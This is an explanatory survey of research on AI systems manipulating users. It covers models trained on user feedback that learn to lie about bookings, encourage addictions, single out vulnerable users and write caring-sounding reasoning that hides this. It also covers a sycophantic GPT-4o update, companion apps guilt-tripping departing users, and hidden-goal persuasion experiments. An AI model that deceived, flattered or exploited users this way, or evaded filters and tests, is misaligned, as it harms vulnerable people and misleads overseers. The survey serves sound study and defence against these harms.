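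When feedback trains the language model's own weights, it also changes which drafts the model writes. Each round of training makes successful tactics more common, and the next round can then reinforce stronger versions that the original model would rarely have written. What the model learns from some users can also affect its answers to others. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) reports that a small amount of malicious feedback from ordinary users was enough to spread false information through a model's answers.

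### Training on simulated ratings

Williams and colleagues gave the first clear demonstration of this with language models. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model whose developer had already trained it to behave safely, and put it in four settings:

| Setting | What the simulated user brings | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | A wish to continue a harmful habit, such as gambling | Encourage the habit |
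| Booking | A request for a ticket, room or table, which fails because of a software error | Claim that the booking had succeeded, or talk the user out of it |
| Advice | Uncertainty about trying something risky, such as smoking | Leave out the drawbacks, so that more users tried it |
| Politics | A question that reveals the user's opinion | Agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

Training repeated these steps:

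1. The model talks to simulated users for one or two turns, starting from situations that another language model has written.
2. A language model playing the user rates each reply from 1 to 10.
3. The best-rated sixteenth of the conversations count as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down.
4. An algorithm called Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) makes the approved replies more likely and the disapproved ones less likely.

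KTO suits this kind of feedback because real users normally rate one reply at a time, and KTO, unlike DPO, doesn't need two competing replies to the same message.

Before training, the model rarely misbehaved, except in some of the advice conversations. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training went on. The same happened with three Gemma-2 models, the largest with 27 billion parameters. Some of the harmful behaviour also carried over to new situations. For example, a model trained only on advice conversations lied about bookings.

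The researchers also asked a model trained in the therapy setting to write out its reasoning before it replied. When it gave harmful advice, such as encouraging an addiction, it nearly always wrote that the advice was for the user's own good. An assessor who relied on the written reasoning would therefore have seen the advice explained as care for the user.

### Why training can single out 2% of users

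In those first runs, every simulated user rewarded harmful replies. That is plausible for bookings, where nobody can see the software error, but not for therapy, where many people would prefer honest advice. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the therapy experiment with a mix of vulnerable and other users, and the model could read a short background note on each one. The notes described vulnerable users as, for instance, too ready to trust the chatbot, and described the others as independent. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the model learned to encourage harmful habits in them and gave nearly everyone else appropriate advice.

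As an invented example, suppose an honest reply gets an average reward of 0.60 from everyone. A manipulative reply gets 1.00 from the vulnerable 2% of users and 0.10 from the rest, who dislike it.

| What the system does | Calculation | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulates everyone | $0.02 \times 1.00 + 0.98 \times 0.10$ | 0.118 |
| Is honest with everyone | $0.60$ | 0.600 |
| Manipulates only vulnerable users | $0.02 \times 1.00 + 0.98 \times 0.60$ | 0.608 |

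Training favours targeting because it has the highest average reward. A designer who monitors that average would see it rise from 0.600 to 0.608, which looks like a slight improvement. If the reward is the share of conversations that get a thumbs-up, a test would need about 59,000 rated conversations with each version to detect the change reliably, and the result would favour the new version. The training algorithm has a much clearer signal because it reinforces what works with each kind of user, and with a vulnerable user, manipulation gets 0.40 more reward than honesty.

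Targeting is worthwhile only if the system can recognise vulnerable users. If a user has probability $p$ of being vulnerable, manipulation earns $1.00p + 0.10(1-p)$ on average, which is more than 0.60 when $p$ is above about 0.56. Because so few users are vulnerable, the system needs a very precise cue to reach that probability. A system that wrongly manipulated more than 1.6% of the other users would lose everything it gained from targeting.

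The cue doesn't have to relate to vulnerability. In one variation, half the users were vulnerable, and the notes about users differed only in favourite colour, which was red for vulnerable users and blue for the rest. The model learned to use the colour faster than it learned to use the notes about gullibility.

Another variation more closely resembles a system that reads users' reactions. Vulnerable users and others began with identical messages, so the model had to infer from the rest of the conversation who was vulnerable. After training, it behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with vulnerable users and 20% of those with others. A system can therefore find vulnerable people without a profile, but not very accurately. Half the users in this variation were vulnerable. If only 2% were, a 20% error rate would make targeting reduce the total reward, given the rewards in the invented example.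 The finding about 2% therefore depends on a clear cue, which a chatbot that stores notes on its users is more likely to have than one that starts each conversation afresh.

Developers have traditionally collected feedback from paid raters, which carries less of this risk. The model usually has no information about the rater, so it can only learn tricks that work on raters in general. When users rate the replies, their messages contain information about the person giving the rating.

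### How the remedies fared

Williams and colleagues tried two main remedies. They first mixed ordinary safety training into each round, which did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. They then used another language model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data. This helped in some settings, but in the booking setting the trained model switched from lying about the booking to subtly discouraging people from making one, which the filter often missed.

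Standard tests mostly missed the problem as well. The researchers tested the trained models for toxic language and for sycophancy, which means flattering users or agreeing with them to please them. Many of the harmful models scored about the same as the original, and the model that targeted 2% of users was indistinguishable from it. Models that had received the extra safety training sometimes scored better than the original while still encouraging harmful habits. Tests can't detect behavior that depends on a cue they don't include.

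### Later experiments

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tested whether high ratings can hide bad advice from real people. They trained two versions of a shopping assistant using simulated customers. One version learned from ratings given straight after the conversation. The other learned from ratings given after the customer had found out whether the product met their needs. Then 200 people did some pretend shopping with one version or the other:

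| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on later ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the chat (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Regretted their decision | 64% | 23% |

People were about equally satisfied with both assistants until they learned the outcome. The version trained on immediate ratings had learned to mislead, for example by claiming that a television had a feature it lacked. Nobody spent real money, but the study shows that a model can learn to mislead from simulated feedback and then mislead people. It also suggests that the timing of the feedback matters a lot.

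El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, found a weaker and less regular effect. They trained two small models to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts that simulated audiences preferred, and told the models to stay truthful. Harmful content such as false claims became more common in nine of ten comparisons, but some of the increases were small in absolute terms. One model's rate of misrepresentation in sales rose by 57%, from about 9 pitches in 1,024 to about 15, which could easily be chance. The same model's rate of disinformation in social media posts rose from 1.7% to 4.8%, which is less likely to be chance, while the other model's fell from 7.8% to 5.5%. Optimising for approval therefore doesn't always make a model less truthful. Presumably it depends on whether false content helps to win over the audience.

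Models can also target vulnerable users without being trained on feedback. In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models a hidden instruction to promote whichever of two options the model would not normally recommend. An airline's assistant, for example, had to promote a \$150 voucher over a \$420 refund. The researchers did no training, yet 12 of the models used customers' distress or money trouble to push the option. Among the nine open models, mentioning money trouble raised the share of exploitative replies by 10.4 percentage points compared with saying that money was no problem, and anxiety raised it by 6.7 points. Customers who admitted to knowing little got slightly fewer such replies than those who claimed some knowledge. One recent model, GPT-6.1-sol, almost never pushed the hidden goal.

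Their developers had already trained these models, possibly using human feedback, so the experiment doesn't show where the behaviour came from. But the result means a designer can't rule out targeting just by switching off learning from users.

### Training on real users' reactions

In Meta's *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict which replies from the company's chatbot would get a heart emoji. They then used it, along with rewards for helpfulness and safety, to train a language model. In a test with real users, the version trained with the most weight on hearts got 28% more of them, but its helpfulness score fell by 16%.

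People often leave a heart when they say goodbye, so training on hearts taught the model to say goodbye more. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, and the model sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to users who hadn't finished. By the standards of real deployments this is feedback gaming, though a fairly harmless case. Two other findings are more worrying. The reward model was poor at telling factual replies from false ones and sometimes penalised justified refusals. The largest increases in hearts came in role-play, relationship support and companionship, where some users are likely to be lonely or distressed. Han and colleagues didn't report whether the model treated those users differently.

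The best-known case is an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. OpenAI released it on 24 and 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it on 28 April. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also thought the ratings had probably amplified the problem, since they can favour agreeable replies. An earlier statement, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. The company described its explanation as an early assessment and didn't publish an experiment that isolated the ratings from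 the other changes. The episode is therefore good evidence that a sycophantic model can reach the public, but weaker evidence that thumbs-up data caused the sycophancy.

Before release, the update did well in automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process and went ahead because of the users' response. It later called this the wrong decision. User approval had influenced both the training and the decision to release, so the review was prone to miss much the same problems as the training.

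### Whether simulated users exaggerate the danger

A sceptic could object that the most alarming results come from simulations built to produce them. Williams and colleagues prompted their simulated vulnerable users to reward harmful replies. In their simulations, the booking software always failed, and users who took the risky action in the advice setting always had a good experience. Simulated users are also easier to persuade than real people. Real feedback is also much scarcer. The simulation scored every conversation, whereas users gave a heart to only about 0.1% of replies from Meta's chatbot. If 2% of users were vulnerable and reacted as often as everyone else, a million replies across all users would get only about 20 hearts from them.

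These are good reasons not to treat the simulated rates as forecasts, and Williams and colleagues don't claim to have measured how common the behaviour would be in reality. Their argument requires only that a small minority of real users reward harmful replies. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence in *Who's in Charge?* that such users exist. They looked for conversations with Anthropic's Claude that could leave people with false beliefs or lead them to act against their own values. In data from users who had rated replies, conversations with a moderate or severe risk of this got a higher share of thumbs-up than average. A reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies also sometimes gave higher scores to the riskier ones.

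In a separate sample of 1.5 million conversations, severe cases of distorted beliefs, the most common risk, occurred in fewer than one in a thousand. Users showed signs of severe vulnerability in about one in 300, well below 2%, and a person in crisis won't necessarily reward bad advice. If the vulnerable group in the invented example were that small, targeting would gain only 0.001 on average, and wrongly manipulating 0.3% of other users would cancel the gain. The small size of the group would make targeting harder for a model to learn, but also harder for people to notice if the model did learn it.

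The evidence from real users therefore supports part of the argument. People reward some replies that are bad for them, and models learn to exploit superficial features of feedback. But none of these studies trained a model on real people's feedback and then found that it targeted vulnerable users. Testing this directly would mean exposing vulnerable people to a model that might harm them, which is one reason Williams and colleagues used simulations. Companies that already train on user ratings could check their records to see whether the replies that gained the most approval after an update went to users who had mentioned distress, loneliness or money trouble. OpenAI recognised the problem with the GPT-4o update within days, but that update affected users generally, and a fault confined to a small group could last much longer.

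## Measuring manipulation in experiments with people

Assessors can test a system on volunteers to find manipulation before users encounter it, whereas a company that searches its records after an update finds it only afterward. These experiments can measure propensity, which is how often the system tries to manipulate people, and efficacy, which is how often it changes what they believe or do. Propensity measures process harm. Efficacy is only a rough guide to outcome harm, because a system can also change someone's mind honestly or for the better.

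### How to run a test

A typical test has six steps:

1. Ask people for their view or choice, on a scale.
2. Randomly assign each person to the system or to a control.
3. Let them talk for a minimum number of turns.
4. Ask for the view again, and offer an action that costs something, such as giving up part of a bonus.
5. Mark every reply for manipulative cues from a fixed list. The marker is usually another language model, which the assessor has checked against human judgements.
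6. Debrief people by telling them what the system was trying to do and which claims were false, and check that they understood.

The control is essential because people change their minds for many reasons. In one of the experiments below, 35% of those who could switch from one investment fund to another did so after reading a few printed arguments. Without the debriefing, participants could go home with a false belief they picked up during the test.

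### Google DeepMind's nine experiments

In March 2026, Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind published nine experiments with 10,101 people. They covered three subjects (public policy, finance and health) in each of three countries, with 3,590 people in the UK, 3,749 in the US and 2,762 in India. The researchers randomly divided people into three groups:

- One group talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which had a covert goal, such as making them prefer the riskier of two funds, and instructions to use specific manipulative cues.
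- Another talked to the same model with a covert goal but no instruction to use cues. Its prompt told it not to deceive people or invent misinformation.
- The control group turned over cards with written arguments. These also favoured one side.

In the policy experiments, people considered a proposal such as letting police use live facial recognition. Afterwards they could sign a petition and donate part of their bonus to a campaign group. In the finance experiments, they split an imaginary sum between a steady fund and a risky one, and could then stake a small real bonus on their split. In the health experiments, they chose between two food supplements and could give up some of their bonus for a trial pack. The researchers had invented the campaign groups, funds and supplements. They debriefed participants with a video, a written explanation and a compulsory quiz.

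The eight cues were appeals to fear, appeals to guilt, false promises, false urgency, pressure to conform, disparaging an out-group ("othering"), casting doubt on the people and institutions around the user, and casting doubt on the user's own perception. In the policy conversations, at least one cue appeared in 30.3% of replies from the model told to use them, and in 8.8% of replies from the model given only a covert goal and told not to deceive. Fear, othering and guilt were the most common cues.

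These rates depend on what the judge model counts as manipulative. It was right about 95% of the time on clear examples, but on a set of difficult ones it agreed with ordinary people on only 57%. Experts agreed slightly more with the judge than with the ordinary people, but even that agreement was weak (0.15, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The gap between 30.3% and 8.8% is too large for such errors to explain, but the 8.8% isn't comparable with a figure from a different judge.

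The rates were much higher with simulated users, at 64.5% and 22.3%. The researchers think this is because simulated users behave differently from real ones. They could also prompt the model more aggressively when no person would see its replies, which may have raised the rates. Whatever the cause, an assessor can't substitute one set of rates for the other.

The next table gives efficacy, calculated from the researchers' counts. "Switched" covers only people who started on the opposite side from the model or cards. "Firmed up" covers everyone else, and means that they moved at least half the remaining distance to the end of the scale.

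| Outcome | Told to use cues | Covert goal only | Cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: switched | 49% | 46% | 31% |
| Policy: firmed up | 56% | 55% | 47% |
| Policy: donated | 15% | 15% | 12% |
| Finance: switched | 65% | 62% | 35% |
| Finance: firmed up | 49% | 42% | 17% |
| Finance: staked the bonus | 62% | 60% | 52% |
| Health: switched | 55% | 41% | 46% |
| Health: firmed up | 59% | 50% | 58% |
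| Health: paid for a trial | 11% | 10% | 10% |

Akbulut and colleagues report these results as odds ratios, which are easy to misread. In finance, 327 people switched and 175 didn't after talking to the model told to use cues, compared with 153 and 282 after reading cards. The odds ratio is

$$\frac{327/175}{153/282} \approx 3.44,$$

but the model didn't make 3.44 times as many people switch. The share rose from 35% to 65%, which is a little under twice as many.

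Both versions of the model clearly changed beliefs about policy and finance more than the cards did. On the measures involving money, only the finance result is statistically clear. In the finance task, people could stake the bonus on their final split, so the result may reflect confidence in that choice as much as agreement with the model. On health, the model with only a covert goal strengthened people's views less than the cards did. The health cards were unusually effective, perhaps because they looked like reviews from other users, and people found the model repetitive on this subject.

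Results also differed between countries, mostly between India and the other two. Indian participants were more likely to commit money in the policy and health experiments, although their existing views strengthened less often. A test in one country or on one topic is therefore weak evidence of how the same system would affect people in another country or on another topic.

### Why more cues did not bring more success

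Akbulut and colleagues conclude that the frequency of cues doesn't reliably predict success. They base this on the policy experiments, the only ones in which they counted cues. The model told to use cues did so more than three times as often as the other model, but the small difference in switching could easily be due to chance, and donations were almost identical (14.7% and 14.6%).

Across all three subjects, the researchers compared the two versions on twelve measures, including how often people signed the petition and asked for professional advice. The instruction to use cues made a clear difference on three, all of them about beliefs rather than acts. The largest difference was in health, where the instruction raised switching from 41% to 55%. Without a count of the cues in those conversations, we can't tell whether they caused the increase. People also rated the version with the instruction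 as more knowledgeable (3.3 against 2.8 out of 5), so the instruction may simply have made a cautious model more forthcoming.

The link in policy may be weak partly because some cues put people off. In conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt, people were less likely to change their beliefs or take the action it was promoting. They were more likely to change their beliefs in conversations where it disparaged an out-group or cast doubt on their surroundings. A total across all eight cues would hide these opposite effects.

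These correlations are uncertain. The researchers corrected them after finding a data-filtering error, and didn't adjust for the number of correlations they tested. The model also chose its cues in response to people, so it may have turned to fear and guilt when they were already resisting, as the persuaders in PersuasionForGood may have done. The results therefore don't show that a frightening message would fail to persuade someone chosen at random.

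Another reason is that the two groups' conversations differed less than the rates per reply suggest. If cues occurred independently, about 37% of five-reply conversations would contain at least one cue at a rate of 8.8% per reply, and about 84% would at a rate of 30.3%. Cues probably cluster, which would lower both percentages, but a fair number of people in the "covert goal only" group must still have seen one.

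The most likely explanation, though, is that other features of the conversations accounted for most of the persuasion. Both versions argued for one side over at least five turns and could answer objections. Hackenburg and colleagues found that facts accounted for much of the persuasion in such conversations, and a reply that uses its words to evoke guilt has less room for facts.

An audit that only reads transcripts therefore can't tell from the number of cues whether a system is changing people's minds. A high count is still a good enough reason to fix the system, because it shows that the system is treating people badly. But a system with a low count isn't necessarily harmless. More than nine in ten replies from the model with only a covert goal contained no cue, and it changed people's views on policy about as much as the other version did. It could do so by choosing which true facts to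 mention, and selective evidence isn't one of the eight cues on the list.

Measuring efficacy alone would be no better, because an honest advocate also changes minds. This study lacks a comparison group in which the model argues for the same option and says openly that it is doing so. An assessor of the charity chatbot could add that group fairly easily, since King (2026), in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, announced that Google DeepMind was releasing the materials needed to run the experiments.

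### Whether named strategies add anything

The selector in a persuasive system usually chooses from a list of named strategies. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such a list makes a manipulative system more harmful. Of the 233 participants, 116 made financial decisions and 117 made emotional ones.

Each person worked through three imaginary situations, such as buying a fitness tracker or dealing with criticism at work. Each had four options, one good and three harmful. The harmful purchases included a product that probably didn't exist and a cheap one with expensive subscription fees. The harmful ways of coping were withdrawing, venting and self-blame. People rated the options, discussed them with GPT-4o for at least ten turns and rated them again.

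GPT-4o played one of three agents. The neutral agent tried to help. The manipulative agent had a hidden goal of steering people to one harmful option. The third had the same goal plus a list of eleven psychological strategies, including flattery, guilt and false urgency.

| Change after the conversation | Neutral | Manipulative | Manipulative with strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial: to a harmful option | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
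| Financial: to the best option | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Emotional: to a harmful option | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Emotional: to the best option | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |

The paper's abstract gives 35.8% and 62.3% for the first two figures in the top row. The figures here fit the rest of the paper's table, whose percentages add up to 100. Moving from one harmful option to another also counts as a change to a harmful option, so not everyone in those rows started with a good choice.

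The hidden goal had a large effect. There is no clear evidence that the strategy list added to it, but the study is too small to show that it adds nothing. With about 40 people in each group, the data would fit a true difference of ten percentage points in either direction. Even the manipulative agent without the list was prompted to reason about the person's beliefs, emotions and vulnerabilities and to pick a strategy before each reply, and it had the person's personality scores. The experiment therefore tested whether a written list helps a model that is already choosing its own strategies.

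When given the list of strategies, the agent mostly avoided the harsher ones. It used guilt in 2.4% of replies about money and 5.1% of those about emotions, and far more often tried to associate the harmful option with pleasant feelings (29.8% and 45.8%). The list may have made the agent's hidden motive easier to notice. In the financial group, 28.9% of people mentioned signs of an ulterior motive after talking to the agent with the list, compared with 13.2% after talking to the agent without it, though this difference could be due to chance. Most people still called both agents helpful.

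Sabour and colleagues also looked for traits that make people easier to manipulate. They found that people with lower self-esteem tended to make worse financial choices. However, they tested 27 personal and situational factors in each of the two domains, and only two of the 54 results passed the usual threshold for statistical significance, about as many as chance alone would produce. The study therefore does little to help predict who is vulnerable. For good ethical reasons, it also excluded people with mental or physical illnesses, including some of those whom a manipulative system might harm most.

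*AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026) reports an online experiment in which disclosing a chatbot's interest did not appear to protect people. Participants chose between two index funds, one of which was better in every respect. A chatbot promoting the better fund raised the share of correct choices by more than 20 percentage points, and one promoting the worse fund cut it by almost 30. The chatbot was just as influential when the researchers presented it as a bank's and disclosed the bank's interest. Telling users whom the charity chatbot works for is still right, but it may not make them more careful.

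### How companion apps respond to a goodbye

These experiments used systems that researchers had told to manipulate. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) instead studied how companion apps already on sale respond when a user says goodbye. Companion apps offer conversation with an artificial friend or partner, and most earn more when users stay longer.

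Researchers had GPT-4o play the user, exchange four messages with a companion and then say it was leaving. They repeated this 200 times with each of six apps, and two people classified the replies. Across five of the apps, an average of 37.4% of replies were manipulative, ranging from 13.5% for Chai to 59.0% for PolyBuzz. Some replies made the user feel guilty for leaving or hinted that they would miss something. Others described the companion physically holding the user back. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on wellbeing, gave no manipulative replies. Including it would lower the average to 31.2%.

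Flourish shows that a companion doesn't have to behave this way. The audit can't show whether the other companies designed the behaviour, trained it in by rewarding longer chats, or allowed it through characters written for role-play. The figures apply only when users say goodbye. Users did so in 12–23% of conversations in three sets of records, but in more than half of the longest conversations.

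De Freitas and colleagues tested whether the tactics work by having 1,161 people talk to a chatbot for 15 minutes and then send a farewell. The chatbot gave one of six replies at random, and people could leave or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a similar exchange and rated how likely they would be to stop using such an app.

| Reply to the goodbye | Further messages | Further seconds | Would stop using it (0–100) |
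|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Hints at something still to say | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Describes grabbing the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Complains of not getting an answer | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| Protests that it is too soon | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| Says it needs the user | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

The replies were assigned at random, so these results don't have the weakness of the correlations for guilt and fear. The needy reply, the closest to a guilt trip, kept people a little longer, but it had the smallest effect of the five and annoyed people about as much as the threatening one. Questionnaire answers suggest that the needy reply didn't work through guilt. Curiosity explained much of the hint's effect. Anger explained some of the extra messages after all five tactics, and enjoyment explained none of them. Three quarters of those who kept writing repeated that they wanted to go.

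The hint is the most worrying tactic for an assessor because it kept people longest and didn't make them more inclined to leave the app. A company that tests replies by time spent and by cancellations would see only an improvement. Some of the effect is automatic, though, since someone who wants to hear the "one more thing" has to reply. The harm in this experiment was also slight, at less than a minute and a half of extra chat. A single session can't show whether the harm becomes serious, because that depends on how often it happens and to whom. In a third experiment, the hint was equally effective after 5 and 15 minutes of conversation, so it doesn't need a long relationship to work.

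### The undisclosed trial on Reddit

In 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich had GPT-4o post replies from anonymous accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and invite others to argue against it. They told no one about the experiment, to avoid the artificiality of a laboratory. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an article for the research group Forethought, reports that the accounts ranked around the 98th percentile of users at changing minds. OpenAI's own test, in which paid raters compared GPT-4o's arguments with ones from people, had put it at about the 78th percentile.

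The accounts also used false identities. One claimed to be a rape victim, another a trauma counsellor and another a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The researchers abandoned the study after a public backlash.

The main objection is that nobody on the forum had agreed to take part. Google DeepMind's participants were also deceived about the funds and charities, but they had signed up for a study, had little to lose and learned the truth within minutes. A forum user who confided in a supposed fellow victim had none of these protections. A later announcement can't reach everyone who read the thread, and it gives members a reason to doubt the next real victim who posts.

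The trial is also weaker evidence than its ranking suggests. It combined arguments with invented life stories, so it can't show how well the arguments would have worked without the lies. The people who started the discussions had asked others to change their minds, which makes them easier to persuade than most. Linch accepts that the study was unethical and unfair, but thinks this made it more realistic, since people who misuse AI for persuasion won't follow ethical rules either. That is a reasonable argument about malicious operators, but it is little help in assessing a system that may not lie, and it doesn't justify repeating the trial.

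### Whether laboratory effects carry over

By late 2026, several writers had begun to ask why so little of this persuasion was visible outside experiments. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) points out that every political campaign and intelligence agency can use models that have beaten expert human persuaders in tests. If the tests reflect how persuasive these models are in practice, the effects should be showing up in the world, but Tadepalli finds no evidence that they are. The essay's explanation, given in its subtitle, is that "AIs can out-debate you, but they can't make you listen".

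Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, agrees that getting attention is the harder part. Researchers pay people to talk to a chatbot, but a campaign has to find strangers who are willing to. Simon cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that, including the cost of reaching people, persuasion by language model costs \$48 to \$75 per persuaded voter, compared with \$100 by traditional methods. That saving is useful to a campaign but would hardly transform politics.

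Linch is more cautious, and places current AI somewhere between an ordinary person and an ordinary professional at persuasion in the broad sense, which includes building relationships and holding attention. Linch gives more weight to the apparent lack of real-world effects than to the experiments, but admits that the evidence is poor.

Laboratory experiments remove many of the things that protect people from manipulation. In Google DeepMind's policy experiments, participants weren't allowed to leave the browser window, so they couldn't look up the campaign group and find that it didn't exist. Sabour and colleagues removed all brand names from the products. Nobody could ask a friend or wait a day before deciding. Measured effects can also fade, and the donation effect that Hackenburg and colleagues found had disappeared within months. King warns that behaviour in the study doesn't necessarily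 predict behaviour in the world.

But the absence of visible effects is weaker evidence than it sounds. Unlike a public campaign advertisement, a conversation with a chatbot is normally visible only to the user and the company. The user may not notice anything worth reporting, just as the analysts in Anthropic's trial didn't when an agent steered them. Surveys and election results won't reveal an effect limited to a small group of vulnerable users. *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics* adds that an attempt that seems to fail can still leave doubts or influence people whom the testers never considered.

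Some effects may also build up too slowly to detect by measuring people once, after a single conversation. *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans* (Gausen, 2025) describes studies by the UK's AI Security Institute that followed people over time. Some participants came to want more AI companionship while enjoying it less.

The argument about attention is convincing for political campaigns and other operators who have to approach strangers. It doesn't apply to a companion app, a shopping assistant or a bank's chatbot, where the user starts the conversation. Researchers have also found manipulative replies in commercial products of these kinds. The lack of visible mass persuasion is a good reason to doubt forecasts that AI will soon decide elections, but it doesn't justify skipping tests of a system that people already talk to every day.

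Companies that run such systems could find out much more. With users' consent, a company could randomly give some of them a version without the strategy selector and compare the two groups' spending, time in the app and complaints. Some months later, it could tell both groups how the system had tried to influence them and ask whether they still stood by their decisions.

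## Limiting what the system may do to persuade

Tests like these find manipulation in an existing system. Designers can also restrict each step of the loop beforehand: which signals the selector reads, which strategies it can choose, what counts toward the reward, what the instruction requires and what the system records.

### Signals and strategies

A designer can forbid the system to infer whether a user is vulnerable. The selector could then register that a user has a question, doubts the charity or has refused, but couldn't estimate whether they are lonely, anxious or easily led. Without such estimates, it is harder for the system to learn during training to single out vulnerable users.

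But the rule can't cover everything users reveal. The user in the opening example mentions losing a job, and a chatbot that ignored this would go on asking for money. A more workable rule is that signs of vulnerability may reduce the pressure on a user but never increase it. If someone mentions money trouble, the chatbot may reply that giving is optional or drop the request, but it must not look for a more moving appeal.

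This rule is hard to enforce when the selector works from an embedding, because the embedding also encodes the message's mood. An assessor can test for this by adding a sentence about distress to a few hundred stored conversations and rerunning the selector. If the selector then makes more requests or turns to emotional appeals, it is breaking the rule, even if its designers didn't intend it to.

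The list of permitted strategies should include giving up. A reward for donations does not train the selector to choose that option, so a fixed rule outside the learned part of the system should also end the attempt after a clear refusal. This rule works only if the system recognises the refusal, and people often refuse politely or indirectly.

### Rewarding decisions that people stand by

To avoid rewarding gifts that donors regret, the designer could wait a week, tell donors how the system chose its appeals, and ask whether they would make the same decision again. Suppose a gift that the donor still endorses is worth 1, a refusal is worth 0 and a regretted gift is worth $-c$. If the donor has probability $q$ of endorsing the gift, the expected reward for obtaining it is

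$$q - c(1-q),$$

which is positive only when $q > c/(1+c)$. With $c = 3$, the selector gains from a gift only if the donor is more than 75% likely to stand by it. Otherwise, it does better to let the user refuse.

Later feedback helped in the experiment with shopping assistants, but many donors won't answer a follow-up question. If the designer counts silence as endorsement, the selector is rewarded for persuading people who don't reply. People may also defend a decision that someone else steered, as most of the analysts in Anthropic's trial seem to have done.

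Another option is to reward the system for leaving people with accurate beliefs. In the earlier example, a donor who has heard only about the charity's successful projects might guess that 90% of its projects meet their targets, when the true figure is 60%. A reward of 1 minus the size of the error would give that conversation 0.7, while one that left the donor with the right figure would get 1. This penalises omissions, but only of facts that the designer knows and thinks to ask about. The system may learn to inform people accurately about those facts and mislead them about everything else.

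### Telling the model to be accurate

The best-tested limit is a line in the prompt telling the model to be accurate. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each person named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. The researchers kept only people who rated it between 25 and 75, then randomly assigned them to a model that argued for the theory or against it. People typically sent four or five messages and then rated their belief again.

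In three of the experiments, the prompt allowed the model to invent evidence. In the other, it removed that permission and told the model always to use accurate and truthful arguments. The table gives the average change in belief, in points. A claim counts as false if a fact-checking model rated it below 40 out of 100.

| Model | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it | False claims when told to argue for it |
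|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | −14.0 | not stated | 3.6% |

When allowed to lie, GPT-4o moved people about equally far toward the theory and away from it. Its ordinary safeguards made almost no difference, since the standard version tried to promote the theory in 97% of conversations. In the first experiment, though, large shifts were more often toward the truth, with 16% of people moving at least 40 points when the model argued against the theory and 7% when it argued for it.

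The accuracy instruction cut the effect of promoting a theory by more than 60% and didn't significantly weaken the case against it. In about 15% of conversations, the model didn't promote the theory as instructed, often because it began to present facts and ended up arguing the other side. Belief in the theory fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. In the rest, the model argued for the theory, but with about 64% of its usual effect. Costello and colleagues attribute the overall reduction largely to non-compliance, but judging by their figures, weaker arguments seem to account for roughly half of it.

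This is encouraging for an honest charity, because the instruction made the model only slightly less persuasive when the facts supported its case. But the evidence is limited, because the researchers recruited the participants for this experiment separately and didn't register it in advance. They also describe the instruction as a proof of concept, since an operator who wants to mislead people can leave it out.

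Safeguards that developers train into a model don't depend on the operator's goodwill. GPT-5.2 had the same permission to invent evidence as the other three recent models, but it promoted the theory in only 21.4% of conversations, argued against it in 62.5% and refused outright in 15.6%. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 complied in 88–97% of conversations. So a strong safeguard is possible, but an operator can't assume that a capable model has one.

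Corrections also worked. After the conversation, people who had heard the case for a theory were told that the model might have lied to them, and a second model went through the first model's false claims. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19.2 points and ended 5.8 points below its level before the conversation. With standard GPT-4o, it fell by 15.4 points and ended 3.2 points below. Because the correction came within minutes, these figures don't show how well it would work on a belief someone had held for months. An operator who misleads people on purpose is also unlikely to arrange a correction.

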